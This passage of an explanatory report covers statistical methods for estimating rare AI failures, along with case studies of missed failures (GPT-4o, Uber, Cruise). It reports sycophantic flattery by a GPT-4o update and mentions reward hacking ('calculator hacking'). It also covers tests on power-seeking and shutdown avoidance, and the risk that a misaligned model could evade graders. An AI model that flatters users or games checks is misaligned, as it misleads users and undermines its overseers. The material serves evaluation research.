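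| Where the seven kinds appeared | Estimated chance per real request |
|---|---|
| All in flagged requests | 0.0028% |
| Six in flagged requests, one in a routine request | 0.042% |
| All in routine requests | 0.28% |

One routine failure raises the estimate 15-fold, so the first figure is much less certain than it looks. Even if all 2,500 or so routine tests pass, the 3/*n* rule still allows a failure rate of about 0.12% on routine requests, more than 40 times the estimate for all missing kinds.

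Weights can't help with inputs that the tests could never include, and fuzzing has the same limit. Böhme's statistical claims cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

### Uses with language models

Two recent papers apply the estimate to language models, but neither counts kinds of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to predict how much new material further sampling would produce. Its kinds are short units of text grouped by syntax, so two paraphrases of the same idea can count as different kinds. This inflates the number of kinds seen once, and the paper therefore treats its results as upper bounds on novelty. A developer who sorted failures by wording would have the same problem, because ten versions of one piece of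 bad advice could count as ten kinds, each seen once.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the estimate to training data. Each question paired with its answer is a kind, except that all "I don't know" answers count as one kind. The share of training examples that occur only once estimates the chance that a new example is of a kind missing from the training data. This helps explain why models invent facts they had little chance to learn, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure a set of tests has missed.

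Counting kinds of failure would require a rule for when two bad answers are of the same kind. The natural choices are to group them by cause, harm or topic, and each would give a different estimate. Böhme's framework also requires that the same input always belong to the same kind, but a model whose answers vary randomly can give different kinds of answer to the same prompt. He suggests treating the random choices as part of the input, which for a language model means classifying each answer instead of each prompt. Failures the grader doesn't recognise would still be missing from the count.

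### Proving that failures are extremely rare

Some systems have to be so reliable that testing alone can't show whether they are. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. The expected wait for a failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

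They also asked whether engineers could reach this level by repairing failures as they appeared. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a system handling ten inputs a second would need 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The shortest time for any of the six programs they examined was 45,000 years.

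Testing is more practical for a system that rarely acts. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same requirement takes about 16 days. A developer can also test many copies of a language model at once, so cost may matter more than time. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim of at most one failure per billion requests takes three billion tests without a failure, which would cost $30 million at one cent each.

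Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If a system has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and the assessor had no prior opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours but only a 0.1% chance of another million. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion more must first observe a billion.

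Prior evidence can make up for limited testing only if it is already very strong. In a simple version of the model, the assessor's median estimate of the time to failure rises by one hour for every hour of testing without a failure. To reach a median of a million hours after 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor must have started with a median of 999,000 hours, so the tests contribute almost nothing to the conclusion.

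The developer's record with similar products is one source of prior evidence. If we start from ignorance and all *n* previous products met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no good measure of similarity for software.

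The structure of a system can provide stronger evidence. Engineers might run several independently written versions and combine their outputs by vote, but in experiments, different versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Formal proofs don't rely on testing, but they apply to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems with few interacting components so that such analysis is possible.

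*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a more specific design that pairs a complex system with one simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning it might never fail. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one has a fault. If the assessor's doubts about the two are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million. Testing can support the failure rate for the complex system, and analysis of the simple system's design may support the estimate that it has a fault.

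A small program could give an assistant this kind of protection against dangerous doses by comparing every recommended dose with a table of safe limits. The argument would then cover overdoses of the drugs in the table but no other kind of failure, because a check simple enough to be possibly perfect can look only for failures that its designer has named.

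## Can a small test predict rare failures in a large deployment?

A small test can sometimes predict rare failures in a large deployment, but only roughly. If evaluators have named the behaviour, can grade it, and draw the test prompts from the same source as the real ones, a test of about 1,000 prompts can often forecast how bad the worst prompt among tens of thousands will be, to within a factor of ten. The experiments behind this claim covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular assistant may require extrapolating much further.

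A failure can be rare because few users send the input that causes it, or because a common input causes it only occasionally. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. A prompt's elicitation probability is its chance of producing a given behaviour in a single answer. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 for a harmful answer and 10,000 people send the prompt each day, the assistant will fail about once a day. A tester who tries the prompt once has a 99.99% chance of seeing no failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

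### Prompts that pass at first

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026) measured how many failing prompts a short test misses. The researchers sent two small models 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark organised around risks named in regulations and company policies. They collected five answers to each prompt, then 150 new answers in a separate run.

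| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, five per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in five answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts responsible for failures with Qwen and three-quarters with Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen passed five times out of five, 16% failed in the longer run.

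Sending every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which clean prompts needed more testing. They trained a model on the first five answers and on features of each prompt's wording and meaning, and scored only prompts from groups the model had not seen in training. The top-ranked 10% of clean prompts contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen. With either method, at least three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top 10%, and a low rank is no evidence that a prompt is safe.

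More prompts fail when models answer each one more times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They compared these with the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful single answer | Prompts with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
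|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama failed on fewer prompts than Qwen at first, but on more prompts after about 1,000 answers each.

False alarms build up like real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of safe prompts as failing after 10,000 answers to each. The figure for Olmo is too low for its answers to have been wrongly flagged that often, at least if the errors fall evenly across prompts, but the other figures could include some false alarms. In the AIR-Bench study, one of the two researchers graded 200 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on only 80% of them.

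### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

Even a test with no failures contains some information about risk. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% is closer to failing than one at 0.0001%, although a single answer to each would probably look equally clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a larger deployment would be. Their method works as follows:

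1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the deployment's prompts, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, work out what share of all the test prompts score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, through the ten points.
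5. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, set the share to 1/*n*, read the score off the line and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape, but it is still an assumption about the model and the prompts.

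Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. For simplicity, the line in this example passes through those two points instead of ten.

| Share of prompts | −ln *p* | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
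| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.05% |

Between the two measured rows, −ln *p* falls by a quarter. If the trend is a straight line, −ln *p* falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in volume, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time. If *p* itself kept rising tenfold instead, it would reach 10% at that volume, 100% at a million prompts and an impossible 1,000% at ten million. The score avoids this because −ln *p* can approach zero without reaching it, which keeps *p* below 100%.

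The forecast depends heavily on the few prompts used to fit the line. If the one-in-1,000 prompt really had a probability of 0.2%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 5.9%; if it had 0.05%, the forecast would be 0.56%. A twofold error in one measurement becomes a threefold or fourfold error in the forecast. Fitting the line to ten points helps, but with 1,000 test prompts, those ten are only the top 1%.

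Small probabilities also add up across prompts. In this example, probably none of the 100,000 prompts has much more than a 2% chance of failing. But if each gets one answer, the riskiest 1,000 together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and found that it could be high even when each prompt looked fairly safe on its own.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

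The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against groups of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

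For safety, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The method, which fitted a line to the top ten scores, underestimated how bad the worst prompt would be 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Its fit depended mostly on ordinary prompts, which contain little information about the extreme ones.

In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed harmful sentence, or one keyword within it. Researchers can calculate the chance of a fixed sentence from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling, which made it practical to test 100,000 prompts. But a model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so the chance of that one sentence understates the risk.

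In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked each answer for a specific keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether any prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. However, finding a keyword is easier than judging whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

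Another experiment used prompts that were not hostile. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant, for fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely answer, the predictions were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the simpler method. A model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has tools and a task.

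### When the line is the wrong shape

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts between the two. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They also suggest that the method could extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That goes well beyond their evidence, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six factors of ten, and their longest test covered three.

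A line can also give a wrong forecast when the prompts don't change. Suppose the model nearly always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 20,000, and everything else follows the table above. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would then still be about 2%, even though the deployment would contain about five prompts that nearly always fail. The ten highest scores would not reveal this, which is again the problem of a missed failure region.

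Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on 7,725 prompts, 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the prompts to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions matched the actual worst risk well. But they split the prompts at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the forecast works for requests that the test set does not contain in any form.

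### Measuring one prompt with fewer answers

All of these forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and small probabilities are slow to measure by plain sampling. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, sampling 10,000 answers produces one failure on average. Doing this for 1,000 test prompts would require ten million answers and still give rough estimates.

Importance sampling works for a model's answers as well as its inputs. The evaluator draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. In one respect this is easier than weighting inputs, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can calculate the exact probability of any answer.

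Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely as it was in the original model. Out of 500 answers, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

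Angell and colleagues built the altered model with activation steering. They recorded the model's internal activity on sets of safe and unsafe examples and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction associated with harmful answers. Adding this direction while the model writes makes such answers more common. Adding too much would make the altered model fail in ways the original hardly ever does, and the estimate would become erratic. They therefore blended the original and altered models' word probabilities, or switched back to the original after the first part of the answer, and chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method.

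On the five models in the table of harmful requests, the estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples, since there was nothing to compare with. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000, including some below one in a billion, therefore have no direct check.

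Estimates that take less compute let researchers measure how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request for help spreading prejudice, Qwen's elicitation probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Differences of several orders of magnitude were common. An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording, and can be a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

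### Changing the model's weights

Steering needs examples of the harmful behaviour, and tuning the steering needs some failures from the model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid both requirements in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered model. In each of 300 rounds, the current version writes 128 answers. The method then adjusts the model's weights to raise a substitute measure that responds before any failure occurs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty becomes stronger when the importance weights grow too uneven.

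The substitute only has to be related to the failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data. They suggest rewarding any attempt to issue the delete command and using a separate rule to identify which attempts count as failures. They did not test this case. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular word or set of words, and the rest were texts that a simple classifier scored as profane. They chose words because the true probability can be calculated accurately even when it is one in a billion.

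The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The figures below are for GPT-2 Small and show how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The final column also accounts for training.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Altered model, after training | Saving in computing time |
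|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words, in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| Three words, one rarer, in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three words, one rarer, in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| One rare word in a 50-token text | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | about 1,100 | about 950× |

Training the altered model takes the same amount of compute however rare the event is, so plain sampling needed about 60 times less compute for the most common event. The altered model reduced compute more than 800-fold only for the rarest single words. Words that could appear in any order were harder than words in a fixed order, because the altered model had to cover every order.

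The estimates are rough even where the savings are large. With 128 answers after training, 95% of estimates for words rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. That is still accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. On ten-token texts, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many answers as GPT-2 Small for the same accuracy, and both models are very small by current standards.

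An altered model can also miss some of the ways a failure can happen, just as weighted inputs can miss a failure region. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights they observe cannot show whether any routes to the failure were missed.

Neither study checked estimates for real categories of harm rarer than about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues measured real harms but could not check their estimates below that rate. Yang and colleagues could check theirs down to about one in a billion, but only for events chosen because they were easy to verify.

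### Random inputs, and the price of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied a different source of chance, so their results are not directly comparable. Their models always pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and the randomness comes from the inputs. They estimated how often a random input makes one particular token come next. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

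Importance sampling over the inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Two other methods avoided this by searching the model's internal activity instead of its input text. The older one, QLD, tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's method moves towards the rare event through a series of rising thresholds. It was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token.

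Which method was better depended on the cost of each kind of error. When the score treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method won or tied. When it punished underestimates heavily, QLD won, because its errors were mostly on the cautious side. One such score, for a true probability *q* and an estimate *e*, is

ln(*e*/*q*) + *q*/*e* − 1.

Lower scores are better: an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero scores infinity, so Parulekar and Liu devised a version of the score that stays finite. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the cautious method, but a developer choosing which of many alarms to investigate might not.

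Searching internal activity can turn up patterns that no real text would produce. The reference values were also uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurred only about four times in more than four billion random inputs.

### What the evaluator has to supply

All of these methods start with a rule for deciding which answers count as failures. Steering also needs examples of failures, and weight training needs a measure that rises as the model gets closer to one. If an assistant developed an unfamiliar way of misleading people, nobody could estimate the probability of eliciting it until someone had described the behaviour and found a way to grade it. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the grader doesn't recognise, in which case the estimate would be precise but too low.

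The evaluator also needs the prompts that trigger failures. If a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers to a particular question about kidney disease, importance sampling over answers can measure that rate only if the test set includes the question in roughly those words. Longer conversations make this harder, because later user messages depend on the model's previous answers. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user, which would make the estimate depend on how realistic the simulated user is. They tested only single questions, on models that answer without first reasoning at length.

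Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent real prompts, refit the line as new prompts arrive and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. The developer would then rely less on old prompts, since the new ones would reflect changes in what users ask. The developer would still have to choose which behaviours to track, and the first warning about a new kind of prompt could come only after users had started sending it.

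## What have evaluation sets missed in practice?

Company accounts and crash investigations describe several failures that testing missed before they reached the public. In most of these cases, changing the sampling weights alone would probably not have caught the failure. The relevant situation had often already come up in real use or road testing, but nobody was scoring the behaviour that went wrong.

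### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company's tests had shown before the release.

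| Test | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one among a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

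No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because the quantitative results were good.

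The A/B test used real conversations, so it probably included plenty of flattering answers. The problem was that the graders were, in effect, the users being flattered. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of ordinary answers but only 1% of flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 25%, the thumbs-down rate falls from 1.95% to 1.75%, and the update looks like an improvement. A larger trial would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong conclusion.

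The training made this worse because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so the A/B test partly measured something the model had just learned to increase. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises a bad plan and regret it a month later.

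With a grader for sycophancy, OpenAI could have found the failure in the conversations it already had. Different sampling weights alone would not have exposed it. Once the grader was in place, weighting would have saved effort, for example by drawing more conversations in which people ask for approval of a doubtful decision.

Giving more weight to the testers' doubts might also have stopped the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgements, even when A/B tests look good. That is a reasonable response, but OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is unclear how many good updates the new rule would delay.

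### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how the software classified her.

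| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
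| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not assume that a person away from a crosswalk might want to cross the road, although it could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. The failure therefore required both a mid-block crossing and an unstable label. A test suite could have covered each of these separately and missed the combination.

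Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks while the cars were driving themselves. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software could not reliably handle the situation. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and had not managed it adequately.

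Road testing can hide this kind of failure. If an operator brakes for a pedestrian, nobody sees what the car would have done, and testers who only count collisions will record a pass. To find the failure, they would have to check the path the software predicted or replay the encounter in simulation without the operator.

The operator is also a kind of grader, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Improving the car can therefore make the operator, the main safeguard during testing, less reliable. In Tempe, the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

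More tests with people crossing in the middle of a block would probably have exposed the prediction failure if testers had checked the predictions as well as the collisions. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, showed that such tests were practical when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

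Uber did not need a test to find another part of the failure. It had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. It did this in Tempe and was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The engineers who wrote this rule already knew what the car would do, so the mistake was judging the risk acceptable.

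### Checking only the operators whom someone reported

Uber's supervision of its operators is a clearer case of bad sampling. Cameras filmed the operators as they drove, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones.

Those 18 cases can't show how common phone use was. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody knows how many recordings the supervisors watched. The recordings they chose were also not typical. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of her videos.

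Random checks would have given every operator a chance of selection. On the night of the crash, the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone. If an operator did that on every trip, ten random moments from the recordings would have about a 98% chance of including at least one such glance. Nobody knows whether she had behaved this way on earlier trips, but if she had, a change in sampling weights alone could have exposed it, because the recordings already existed and a supervisor could easily have recognised the problem.

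### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first, and the impact had thrown her into the taxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are relative to the taxi's impact:

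- **7.9 seconds before:** The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The taxi keeps accelerating because it predicts that she will have left its lane in time.
- **4.8 seconds before:** The taxi's own predictions put her and the other car on a possible collision course, but its software does not consider that they might collide.
- **2.9 seconds before:** The other car hits her.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact.
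- **0.25 seconds before:** The taxi sends its first command to brake.
- **Impact:** The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies the collision as a side impact.
- **1.8 seconds after:** Having stopped for about a twentieth of a second, the taxi starts to pull over with the woman underneath.
- **8.8 seconds after:** It comes to a final stop.

One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them after the collision but did not identify or track them.

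The commissioned reports excluded safety engineering, so they did not assess how Cruise had tested for such collisions. That makes it harder to tell whether this blind spot arose because Cruise's simulations could not produce a person trapped under the car or because they gave that possibility too little weight. According to Koopman, staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They said this after the crash, but people who think that way are unlikely to have tested the scenario much.

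Ordinary driving would have taken a very long time to reveal the failure. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, repeats the company's statement that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles.

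| If the fault causes such a collision once every | Chance of none in 5 million miles | Miles needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 61% | 30 million |
| 100 million miles | 95% | 300 million |

A clean record over five million miles was therefore weak evidence that the fault did not exist. Whether the record was clean may also depend on what one counts. NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. These reports may not contradict the company's figure, because a crash can involve a pedestrian without injuring anyone.

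Simulation could have reached the fault much sooner if each run had started with a collision. If one collision in 200 leaves a person under the car, about 600 simulated collisions, drawn in realistic proportions, would have a 95% chance of including such a case. No set of weights would have exposed the fault unless the simulator reproduced the sensors' blocked view close to the car and the grader counted any movement with a person underneath as a failure. With both in place, extra weight on collisions might well have exposed it.

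### What should the new tests cover?

After a failure, developers usually add tests for it and must decide how broadly to define the failure region. According to the recall report, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. Koopman argues that the woman was at least partly on the taxi's bonnet before it ran over her. If he is right, a test that starts with a person already lying on the road would leave out part of what happened.

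The region could also be much larger. Koopman points out that the woman, trapped in the next lane by oncoming traffic, might have seen the other car coming and run back in front of the taxi. A person stranded in the road who may suddenly change direction is a far more ordinary danger than a person thrown there by another car. Developers who tested only the exact crash would miss these other situations.

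Cruise reported that its new software would have kept the taxi still after the collision. That fixes the dragging but doesn't address the taxi's slow reaction before the impact. Uber ran a later version of its software on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

Both results are encouraging, but each company was testing a repair on the case that had prompted it. A better check would vary the pedestrian's position, speed and clothing, what she was carrying, and the lighting. It would also include some variations the engineers had not seen while making the repair.

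### When use moves away from the tests

An evaluation can also become outdated as people change how they use a system. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Such use had not been a primary focus of the company's safety work. In the same month, OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a small shift in what they asked about could affect millions of them.

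Suppose personal advice grows from 1% to 10% of requests while a set of 3,000 tests keeps its old proportions. The set contains 30 such requests when it should contain 300. New weights can correct the proportion, but a grader that scores only whether an answer seems helpful will still pass flattering answers. When people start relying on a system for something new, evaluators have to update their graders as well as their samples.

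Replaying recent conversations can catch a behaviour that ordinary use already triggers, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. It helps less with a new kind of model, because no earlier use resembles what the model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks had revealed failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company had paused access. Reweighting a set of short tests can't reveal a failure that develops only over a long task.

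### Why cases can't give a failure rate

These cases prove that serious gaps occur, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because they aren't a random sample. A failure becomes a public case if it causes visible harm, an outsider discovers it, or a company chooses to describe it. Failures that testing caught before release, or that nobody noticed, seldom attract the same attention.

Cruise's handling of its crash shows how much can depend on disclosure. By the morning after the crash, its leaders knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, but they did not explain this in their first meetings with regulators and never told the press. The law firm's report, which Cruise commissioned with General Motors, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection. It found no evidence that they had set out to mislead anyone. Even so, people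 outside the company might never have learned of a less serious failure with no outside witnesses.

Estimating a rate from a single case gives a range too wide to be of much use. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by early May 2025. If the sycophantic update was one of the five, the observed rate of withdrawn updates is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. For Cruise, one pedestrian injury in five million miles is compatible with anything from one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million. Both ranges also assume a period chosen in advance, but people examined these records because something had gone wrong.

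Case studies also make it hard to tell a failure of testing from a failure of judgement. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something seemed wrong, and Uber's engineers knew about the one-second delay in braking. Better evaluation would have given both companies stronger evidence, but either might still have gone ahead.

### How much of this was foreseeable?

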